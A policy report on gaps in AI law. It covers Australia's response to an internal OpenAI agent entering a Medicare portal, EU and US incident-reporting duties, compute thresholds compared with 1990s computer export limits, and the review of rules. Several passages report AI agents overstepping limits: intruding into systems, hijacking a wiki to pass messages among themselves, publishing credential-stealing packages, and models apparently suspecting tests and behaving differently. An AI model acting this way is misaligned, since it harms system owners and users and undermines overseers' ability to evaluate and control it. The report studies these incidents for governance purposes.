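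On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes three of them from the department's page. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. These protections would be modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies share about cyber incidents.

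Recommendation 8 is that the Attorney-General's Department consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, a "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company neglected to do, but would not need to find a person who meant to break into a computer.

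The government did not publish the review's findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed that the country already had very good cyber protections. The public therefore knows what the reviewers want the government to consider, but not which laws they found inadequate or why.

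Albanese also announced planned legislation the same day. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce safety and security standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with changes to the standards. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which would provide technical oversight.

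Albanese announced this plan quickly, 52 days after his office learned of the incident. But the government does not intend to introduce the legislation until 2027, so the repair lag has not ended.

### Was there a gap in the law?

Nobody has publicly established that Australia's criminal law failed to cover what happened. The Guardian, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. When reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said it should never be possible to argue "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". His remark suggests ministers were worried about offences that require intent, but it is not a legal finding.

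There is better evidence for a second gap, which is that developers have no duty to report such incidents promptly. In their joint statement, ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" rather than unlawful. The reviewers also asked the government to consider mandatory reporting, which they probably would not have done if an existing rule had clearly required it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support such a duty.

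Part of the problem was security rather than law. The portal had a weakness that a human intruder could presumably have used too. Australia's auditor-general had already found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations, according to a summary by the auditor-general's office (ANAO).

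### What each method had found beforehand

The stress test came closest. Good Ancestors published it ten months before the agent entered the portal, and it included a scenario in which an agent breaks into confidential databases while doing market research. The real agent was researching medical spending. Good Ancestors had also raised the problem of the missing guilty mind, which the government's lawyers now have to consider. Officials had some chance to hear these concerns, because Good Ancestors sent the Home Affairs department a submission on AI risks ten days after publishing the test.

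The scenario only partly matches what happened in June. In the scenario, a customer gives an agent a task and the agent goes too far, but in June OpenAI was running the model internally and there was no customer. This matters for anyone who relies on general law to make businesses careful about the agents they deploy, because no Australian business had deployed this one. The Australian government could perhaps sue OpenAI, but the damage was so small that a lawsuit would do little to deter the next company. The delay that ministers complained about is also a separate problem from the lack of a guilty mind.

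None of the three statute reviews named in the National AI Plan covered computer crime or AI incident reporting. But the TGA and the health department had each found offences in their own statutes that might not apply if an AI system took the place of a person.

Both reviews had found laws that assumed, without saying so, that a human commits the forbidden act. An official who compared the two findings could have asked which other offences relied on the same assumption, and computer intrusion would have been an obvious one to check. But both reviews ended before the government told regulators to report gaps to the institute, and each reviewer was responsible only for its own laws. A combined list of findings would have revealed the pattern without any forecasting or knowledge of OpenAI's models.

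Security agencies gave accurate warnings about the technology. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory*, written for government bodies, predicted that frontier AI would worsen the danger from old systems and known weaknesses, causing a "vulnerability storm". Eight days before the agent entered the portal, ministers launching a new stage of the national cyber strategy pointed to rapid jumps in capability from AI (Australian Government's *Securing our future* (2026)). Three days after the agent's entry, while the incident was still unknown in Canberra, Australia's cyber agency and its partners warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years" (ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026)).

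Like most horizon scans, these warnings did not lead anyone to a particular offence or reporting rule. Their advice to people who run computer systems was to secure them, which was right for Services Australia.

Officials identified the reporting gap before the Medicare incident became public. On 18 September, the journalist cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the government's consultation on its national standards covered safety arrangements for frontier models, including reports of "rogue AI". The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the portal incident only the next day. The officials who wrote the proposal had probably learned from incidents overseas. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and on 5 September it confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German-language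 wiki.

### What incident reports can reveal

Those foreign cases suggest that incident reports can expose a gap in a country where the incident did not happen. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused, or could have caused, harm to people, property or the environment. This includes near misses, which are especially useful for checking laws because they can reveal a problem before it harms anyone. The Medicare incident resembled a near miss. Albanese called its direct implications minor but said a similar event elsewhere might be more serious.

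An incident report can settle questions that a statute review or a scenario leaves open. From June on, an official could no longer dismiss as fiction the idea of an agent breaking into a government database during routine research, and had to explain which law was supposed to prevent it, who had been responsible, and why nobody had known for three months. The incident also showed that requiring the victim to report would not be enough, because only the developer had a record of what the agent had done, and Services Australia had nothing to report until OpenAI wrote to it.

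Reports might also correct the selection of scenarios for stress tests, because the people who design the tests choose dangers they have already imagined. The wiki case was odder than most scenarios. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents occupied the site for two months, produced about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, so a reporting system should accept information from people other than the company involved.

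### How the EU's reporting duty can miss incidents

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already imposes the kind of duty Australia is considering. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but LawAI argues that the law did not clearly require it to do so.

The Act's drafters first wrote rules for AI systems with specific purposes, such as software for hiring. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident to those models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only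 harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

The European Commission has tried to close this gap through interpretation. In its guidelines, it treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed contains similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks they cannot see for themselves. But neither document binds a court, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can rely on the wording of the Act. In Brownsword's terms, the gap is a descriptive disconnection, which the drafters created when they added a new subject to the law but kept the old definition.

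A second limit is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether it covers purely internal ones. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural reason for a duty to report, and thinks a proper report would then also have to cover the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the attack.

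The Medicare incident might fall outside both limits, because it caused no known death, physical damage or lasting disruption, and the agent was an internal model. If Australia copied the EU's wording, its new duty might not clearly cover the incident that prompted it. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the incident. OpenAI did not report an earlier case, in May 2026, when its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

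Other guidance does not fill these gaps. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to reporting incidents that involve high-risk AI systems, explicitly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the draft assumes one system and one failure at a time. Harm can build up through many small interactions between agents, none of which would justify a report alone.

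### Why a clear duty would still be too slow

Even a well-written reporting duty takes effect only once a company knows about an incident. Suppose Australian law had required OpenAI to report within three days of recording the incident. If OpenAI recorded it on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the 54 days before that would have been no shorter. To shorten that period, a government has to require companies to look for incidents. LawAI recommends that California, which is considering changes to its own reporting law, add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company gains nothing by failing to check. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

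Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. One Australian recommendation, a "failure to prevent" offence, would give developers a stronger motive to control their agents, but a developer that reported an incident might be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Another recommendation, protection for disclosures, would reduce that fear, but if it were too generous it would also reduce the penalty for carelessness. Aviation regulators address this by protecting people from sanctions when they report incidents, and LawAI suggests that the EU could offer a weaker form of that protection. Australia could protect the contents of a report made promptly while still letting investigators gather evidence by other means, though it has not yet decided what form the offence or the protection will take.

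The parliamentary inquiry proposed a way to rely less on the company's willingness to report problems. In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, its members from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. They also wanted a permanent parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and quickly review new regulation when necessary. Unlike the AI Safety Institute, this inquiry would have direct access to legislators.

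A report also has to reach someone who will think about the law. OpenAI's email went to a security team, which confirmed the weakness and fixed it. The team had no reason to ask whether the criminal law was written on the assumption that an intruder would be human. If the email had gone no further, the portal would have become safer but the statutes would have stayed the same. The reporting system needs someone to read each incident report and ask which rule should have prevented the incident, much as a lawyer on a horizon-scanning team would do with a new technology.

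### How much one case can prove

The incident somewhat supports the view that the worst gaps lie where no regulator is responsible. No regulator had the job of monitoring OpenAI's internal models, and the people who warned about such agents were outsiders who had looked across sectors. But the stress test's threats were broad, and by 2025 many AI researchers expected agents to exceed their instructions, so one early match is not very surprising. The match also does not confirm the experts' ratings, which concerned far greater harm.

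Those who prefer to rely on existing law can point out that waiting did little harm. The government found out, judged the harm minor and announced new rules within two months. It had promised such rules in the National AI Plan if existing law proved inadequate. This defence depends heavily on luck, since the government had no influence over which files the agent reached or whether OpenAI chose to write. Whether the incident refutes their view of the criminal law depends on the unpublished findings. If the reviewers concluded that existing offences covered a reckless developer, the failure was in enforcement.

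For supporters of a standing watch, the case is mostly a missed opportunity. The TGA and the health department had each found part of the problem by reading their own statutes, so the method worked as far as anyone used it. The institute that might have combined their findings was new, and this case does not show whether it would have done so with more time.

It is also unclear whether acting on any of the warnings would have kept the agent out. An Australian law on testing models before release might not have applied to an American company's internal model. The duties proposed in November would cover security during development, but Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have breached them.

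A fairer comparison of the methods would include warnings about problems that never happened. The AI Safety Institute could make this possible by publishing every gap that regulators report to it, with the date and the law concerned, before anyone knows which gaps will cause problems.

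## Do the triggers in frontier AI laws still catch what they were meant to catch?

Laws on advanced AI mostly use numbers to decide which models and companies they cover. Anyone can compare a number in a statute with current technology, so officials should notice when a number stops working sooner than they would notice a failed unstated assumption. The United States once used a similar number to control exports of powerful computers. Government advisers reported a way to get around it in 1999, but officials did not replace it until 2006.

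### Export limits on powerful computers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to many countries, because the machines could help a government design weapons. Officials ranked computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, told exporters to work out how many calculations each processor could do in a second, adjust for the length of the numbers it handled, and combine the results into one score for the machine. The rule also raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

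In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. In Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers and up to 2,000 MTOPS to military customers without a licence. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), officials expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be widely available within two years, and they wanted a policy that would work for 18 to 24 months. They left the civilian limit unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it five times in less than three years.

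The table gives the Tier 3 limits. The later figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), its rule of March 2000, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) and a rule in the Federal Register (2002).

| Rule published | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
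|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. In 1996 officials had determined that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses, yet the civilian limit passed that figure in 1999. The bureau raised the military limit to 6,500 because it considered computers of that speed too widely available to control. The limits followed what the government could still keep from other countries, even when that left out computers it had once thought dangerous.

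Buyers could also get round the limits by linking smaller computers together. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says that a Commerce Department advisory committee described such clusters in May 1999. The clusters used readily available parts and reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit at the time. A company could legally export every computer in a cluster without a licence. GAO recommended that Commerce convene experts to find a better system. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but they provided no documents to show this when GAO asked for them.

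The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced the MTOPS measure. It explains that MTOPS did not properly distinguish ordinary processors from vector computers, specialised machines that mattered more for national security. MTOPS also counted calculations on short numbers, which makers of cheap processors had added for multimedia, and so overstated those processors' power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The new measure counted only calculations on long numbers and gave vector processors three times the weight of others.

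The new measure did not stop anyone from building a cluster. Officials set the new limit partly to account for clusters that already existed in China, and focused on specialised machines that few companies made. They expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, or only six fewer in six months, so the old limit had been catching little. The new limit also went out of date, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records that officials later raised it.

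The 2006 rule also corrected an oversight. Before approving certain sales to countries that supported terrorism, the government had to notify Congress, unless the computer's speed was 500 MTOPS or less. By 1998 the relevant controls started at 2,000 MTOPS, so no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify for the exemption. Officials raised the main limit several times, but the bureau admits that they "repeatedly overlooked" the 500 MTOPS limit. The mistake did no harm because the outdated provision was an exemption, but if it had been a duty, the same oversight would have removed a protection.

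The rule on weapons of mass destruction needed no such updates, because a company still needed a licence to sell any computer, however slow, for use in a programme to develop them. But the rule depended on knowing what the customer planned to do, which is much harder to find out than a computer's speed.

### The triggers now in law

Frontier AI laws base their triggers on the number of operations used to train a model. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. 10,000 chips that each did 10^15 operations a second would take about 12 days to reach that number. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. The Act applies regardless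 of revenue, but it may not cover models used only internally.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

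Other duties depend on release. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Letting someone use the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, and a large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same triggers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute, revenue and release conditions for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires safety frameworks and independent audits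 from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical". Matching thresholds simplify compliance, but a model that falls outside one state's definition will usually fall outside all three.

The state laws also repeat a weakness of MTOPS. They count every integer or floating-point operation equally, whether the numbers are long or short. Developers can train models with shorter numbers to get more operations from the same chips, so two models with the same count may have had different amounts of useful training.

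### When the same capability takes less training

A compute threshold relies on the assumption that a model needs at least that much training compute to become dangerous. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. If a capability now takes C operations, and that number halves every h months, then after t months it will take C × 2^(−t/h).

If the computation needed to train a model with a given capability halved every eight months, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, after three halvings. A developer could then reproduce it with an eighth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption.

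Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the eight-month rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using models released between 2012 and 2023. Their range was roughly five to 14 months. After two years, the capability would take about 3.6 × 10^23 operations at the five-month rate and about 3 × 10^24 at the 14-month rate. They measured how well models predicted text, so the rate may differ for a dangerous skill such as planning a cyberattack. It may also have changed since 2023.

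How soon a capability can be built with less compute than a law's threshold depends on how far above the threshold the first model with that capability was. If that model used ten times the threshold and the compute needed halved every eight months, it would fall to the threshold in about 27 months. If the model was only just above the threshold, a slight improvement in training would be enough. Delays before a law takes effect also matter, because the compute needed keeps falling in the meantime. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, but the duty to publish a framework begins about 18 months later. At the same illustrative rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the law was enacted would take about 2.1 × 10^25 when the duty begins.

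Companies are spending more on training, so more models will exceed any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will not be among the most capable models of their time. A legislature that wanted to cover only the leading models would therefore have to raise the threshold, as American officials did with computer exports, while one that wanted to keep covering the same dangerous capability would have to lower it.

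California's legislature chose mainly to follow the leading models. It wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and it might then need to pass more legislation. Few legislatures state the assumption behind a trigger so plainly. The findings do not specify what evidence would show that the assumption had failed, though a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

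### Capability that the training count leaves out

A model can also become more capable after training. A user can let it reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or run many copies that divide up the work. These methods all use computing power, but the state laws count only the power used to train or modify the model. A model below the threshold might therefore do something dangerous that people had seen only from a larger one. Running many copies is the closest parallel to the computer clusters of 1999, because enough copies of a small model may do what lawmakers expected only from a large one.

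The computing power used after release also matters for models above the threshold, because developers assess risk before release and have to guess how much users will later give the model. If a customer uses a thousand times more computing power on a problem than the testers did, the published assessment may understate what the model can do. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but running the same model for longer probably does not count as modifying it.

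Developers can also avoid a computing threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large model's skill without repeating its training. Under the state laws, the small model's total includes the computing used for its own training and later modifications, but nothing in the definition clearly adds the computing used to train the large model. The European Act's recitals do list the generation of synthetic data as part of training, which would include the computing used to produce the large model's outputs, but not the much larger amount used to train that model.

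Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* says the original Act, signed in December 2025, had two alternative definitions of a frontier model. One was based on training compute. The other covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Legislators left out the second definition when they replaced the text in 2026 to match California's. A company that distils its own frontier model still has duties for the large model, but the small one may fall outside the Act even if it is almost as capable.

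The original Act also required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, in addition to exceeding 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As chips become cheaper, the same training costs less, so an equally capable model could have fallen outside the definition.

### Small companies and unreleased models

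The revenue condition works only if a company able to build one of the most dangerous models already has large sales. That is plausible for a company that pays for training out of its sales, but investors can give a new company billions of dollars before it has a product, and the law counts revenue, not money raised. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, even a company that is growing very quickly can avoid the heavier duties for months. The rule on affiliates does stop a large company from avoiding them by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

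The release condition makes sense only if a model can do little harm before outsiders can use it. That assumption is hard to defend for AI agents, because an internal OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal. A company can also use a model for months to write software or do research before releasing it.

The state laws partly account for this. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but an amendment replaced this with confidential summaries to the state,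 according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Officials can learn about a risky internal model from these summaries, but outside researchers cannot.

The conditions leave a larger gap when they combine. Suppose a company with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally. The company is a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish a framework or send internal-use summaries, because its revenue is too low. It does not have to publish a transparency report either, because it has not deployed the model. It must still report any critical safety incident, and it must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But without such an incident, the state might not know that the model exists.

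### What a test can show

Several of these duties depend on tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the state laws require large developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they act on the results. These duties protect people only if a model behaves in a test much as it would in normal use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a frontier model often suspected during tests that it was being evaluated.

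That suspicion matters most for tests of whether a model *will* misbehave, because good behaviour may show only that the model detected the test. Tests of whether a model *can* do something dangerous are less vulnerable, since a model that produces a working cyberattack has shown that it can. A failure to do it is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. Illinois will require an independent audit of whether the company complied with the law, but a company could run every test it promised and pass the audit even if the tests no longer predicted how the model would behave.

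Testing a model can also be dangerous. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's account of agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. But the state laws do not treat giving a model to an outside evaluator as deployment, so a developer need not publish a transparency report before such tests.

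The state laws also assume that a model adds little risk when it provides information the public can already get elsewhere. Companies don't have to assess the risk from such information if it is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The assumption is reasonable when the hard part is finding a fact, but someone planning an attack may have to find hundreds of scattered facts, put them in order and correct mistakes, and a model can help with all of that. A court might decide that the scattered facts were not in a "substantially similar form" to the model's answer, and then the exclusion would do little harm. Researchers can test the assumption by giving one group of beginners a model and another only a search engine, then comparing how well they do on a harmless version of the task.

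### Why keep a threshold at all?

Supporters of compute thresholds do not claim that compute measures danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Heim and Koessler think compute alone should not determine what precautions a developer has to take.

Compute has practical advantages in that role. A developer can estimate how many operations it will use before training begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The calculation is also cheap and hard to dispute. When California's annual reviewers recommend changes, they must consider similar factors, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

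Outsiders can make useful estimates of a model's training compute from what is known about the company's chips and how long it trained the model. Schwab and colleagues used such estimates to decide which countries had a frontier developer under California's threshold. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models but fell below the threshold. Their study of 20 jurisdictions would have taken far longer if Schwab and colleagues had needed to test every company's models for dangerous capabilities first.

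A threshold also exempts thousands of small projects that pose little risk. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy* that rules are generally blunter when they apply further from the final user. A rule for model developers can address a danger shared by every product built on the model, but it has to apply before anyone knows exactly how people will use the model. A simple numerical threshold may be acceptable for deciding where regulators look first.

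The weakness of this defence is that a first filter can correct only one kind of mistake. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold will assess it, find little risk and lose only some time. But the law does not require any further assessment of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A first filter should therefore err on the side of including too many models, provided that the duties at that stage are light. The EU's lower threshold does this better than the American ones, and the Commission can correct some misses by designating other models.

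Governments could also check how much the threshold misses. Each year, a public testing body could choose some models below the threshold, including distilled ones, and give them the same tests as the largest models. If a small model matched the dangerous capabilities of a large one, officials would have evidence that the threshold had stopped working, whatever the average rate of progress. The testing body would need to repeat the tests with different amounts of computing power, since a model that fails when given a minute to work might succeed when given a day.

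The table lists signs that officials could watch for. Developers hold most of the data, so officials who rely on public information will see some of these signs late or not at all.

| Provision | What it assumes | Sign that the assumption has failed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Dangerous capabilities need at least this much training | A model below the threshold matches one above it on a test of a dangerous capability | Developers know the compute; public institutes and other testers have the scores |
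| Count limited to training and modification | Extra computing at the time of use adds little | A model below the threshold passes such a test when given more time or more attempts | Testers, cloud companies and large customers |
| No clear addition for the model that supplied the training data | A small model does not inherit a large model's skills | A distilled model scores nearly as well as the large one | Both models' developers; the large model's developer may also have records of bulk requests |
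| Revenue above $500 million | Only companies with large sales can build the riskiest models | A company with lower revenue trains a model above 10^26 operations | The company, its investors and its cloud provider |
| Transparency report on deployment | A model does little harm before release | Internal use lasts for months before release, or an internal model acts outside the company | Developers; state offices receive confidential summaries from large ones |
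| Duties based on test results | A model behaves in tests as it does in normal use | The model's written reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour differs between tests and normal use | Developers, and outside testers who can see the reasoning |
| Exclusion for publicly accessible information | A model adds little to what people can already find | Beginners with a model do much better than beginners with a search engine | Developers and institutes that run such trials |

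## Who can change a rule once a gap is found, and how fast?

An official who notices that a compute threshold has stopped working usually has no power to change it. People stay unprotected until someone with that power makes a new binding rule or a court reinterprets the old one.

### Five ways to repair a rule

The table compares the main routes. The times come from single cases, several of them well known because they were unusually fast or slow, so they do not show how long each route normally takes.

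| Route | Who decides | How long it has taken | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court interpretation | Judges, once someone sues | About nine weeks from the High Court's ruling on cloned embryos to the Court of Appeal's; 25 years to settle a phrase in the US computer crime law | The statute's wording, and appeal to a higher court |
| Regulator's guidance | The regulator | About eight months from public complaints about Ofcom's silence on chatbots to its answer | A court can disagree |
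| Delegated legislation | A minister or agency, using a power in a statute | Under three years for five increases in US computer export limits; 18 years for a rule on engineered crops that a court then annulled | Limits in the statute, sometimes a veto by the legislature, and review by courts |
| Expiry clause | The legislature, which sets an end date and must vote again to keep the law | Ten years for the US assault weapons ban of 1994 | The law ends if nobody renews it |
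| New statute | The legislature | 19 days for the British ban on reproductive cloning; 20 years for an effective American steamboat law | Debate and a vote |

Judges and regulators can act without new legislation, but they have to work within the law's existing wording. A regulator can issue guidance without waiting for a lawsuit, though a company may ignore it in the hope that a court will read the law differently. Dickinson argues that agencies turn to guidance because formal rulemaking has become slow and legally risky, and that relying on it makes them less accountable to the public.

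Delegated legislation lets a minister or agency fill in or update the details of a law. For example, Parliament gave ministers a power over chatbots in April 2026, but a chatbot outside the Online Safety Act stays outside the Act until ministers use that power.

An expiry clause forces legislators to reconsider a law. This is risky for a safety law because people lose its protection if legislators disagree or are busy. The assault weapons ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A review clause keeps the law in force while someone examines it, but legislators can ignore the result.

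### Rules with revision built in

Setting a review date alone does not provide new evidence to review. Planned adaptation builds into a rule a commitment to gather evidence on how the rule works and to revise it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for American programmes that did both.

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules. But only Bush's 90-day review in 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did, and an economist who had advised on it later found it hard to identify any specific change that resulted from it.

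McCray and colleagues examined 32 initiatives, most of them in health, safety and the environment. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that an agency had carried out the initiative or had made substantive changes to its rules. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence under some of the remaining initiatives, and gathered evidence without changing any rules under others. For instance, the road safety agency published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

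Five programmes passed. They covered air pollution, aviation safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews. The agency first measured all suspended particles because early concern was about visible smoke. Research then linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, so the agency limited those under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. The reviews changed what the rule measured as well as how much it allowed. American export officials,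 by contrast, raised their limit on computer speed five times before they replaced the measure.

The air reviews often ran late, and the agency began several only after opponents had sued and a court had ordered it to proceed.

Aviation safety works without a timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, studies near misses and sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations on the doors. The board has since made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

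McCray and colleagues noticed that in each programme, someone outside the regulator, often Congress, had imposed the arrangement. The people who assessed the evidence were also separate from those who decided whether to change the rule.

McCray and colleagues rejected 27 of the 32 initiatives they surveyed, but many of those had never attempted planned adaptation, so 27 in 32 is not its failure rate. They also did not measure how much the five programmes improved safety. They called the medicines programme weak because it relied on busy doctors to suspect a drug they had prescribed and report it. Both nutrition programmes had lost their regular funding. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) summarises a later conference that applied planned adaptation to driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

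### Writing down what a law depends on

A reviewer also has to know which facts to check. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this while helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. The method, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions it depends on. The Army had been extending current trends into a likely future, which works poorly in a period as uncertain as the end of the Cold War.

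A legislature could also apply their five-step method to a statute. For example, a privacy law might exempt patient records once a hospital has removed the names.

1. The planners list the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly. Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption of this kind "load-bearing". Here, the exemption assumes that restoring the names takes slow, skilled work.
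2. They ask which assumptions could fail within the period they are planning for. Cheap AI agents that search the web could defeat this one.
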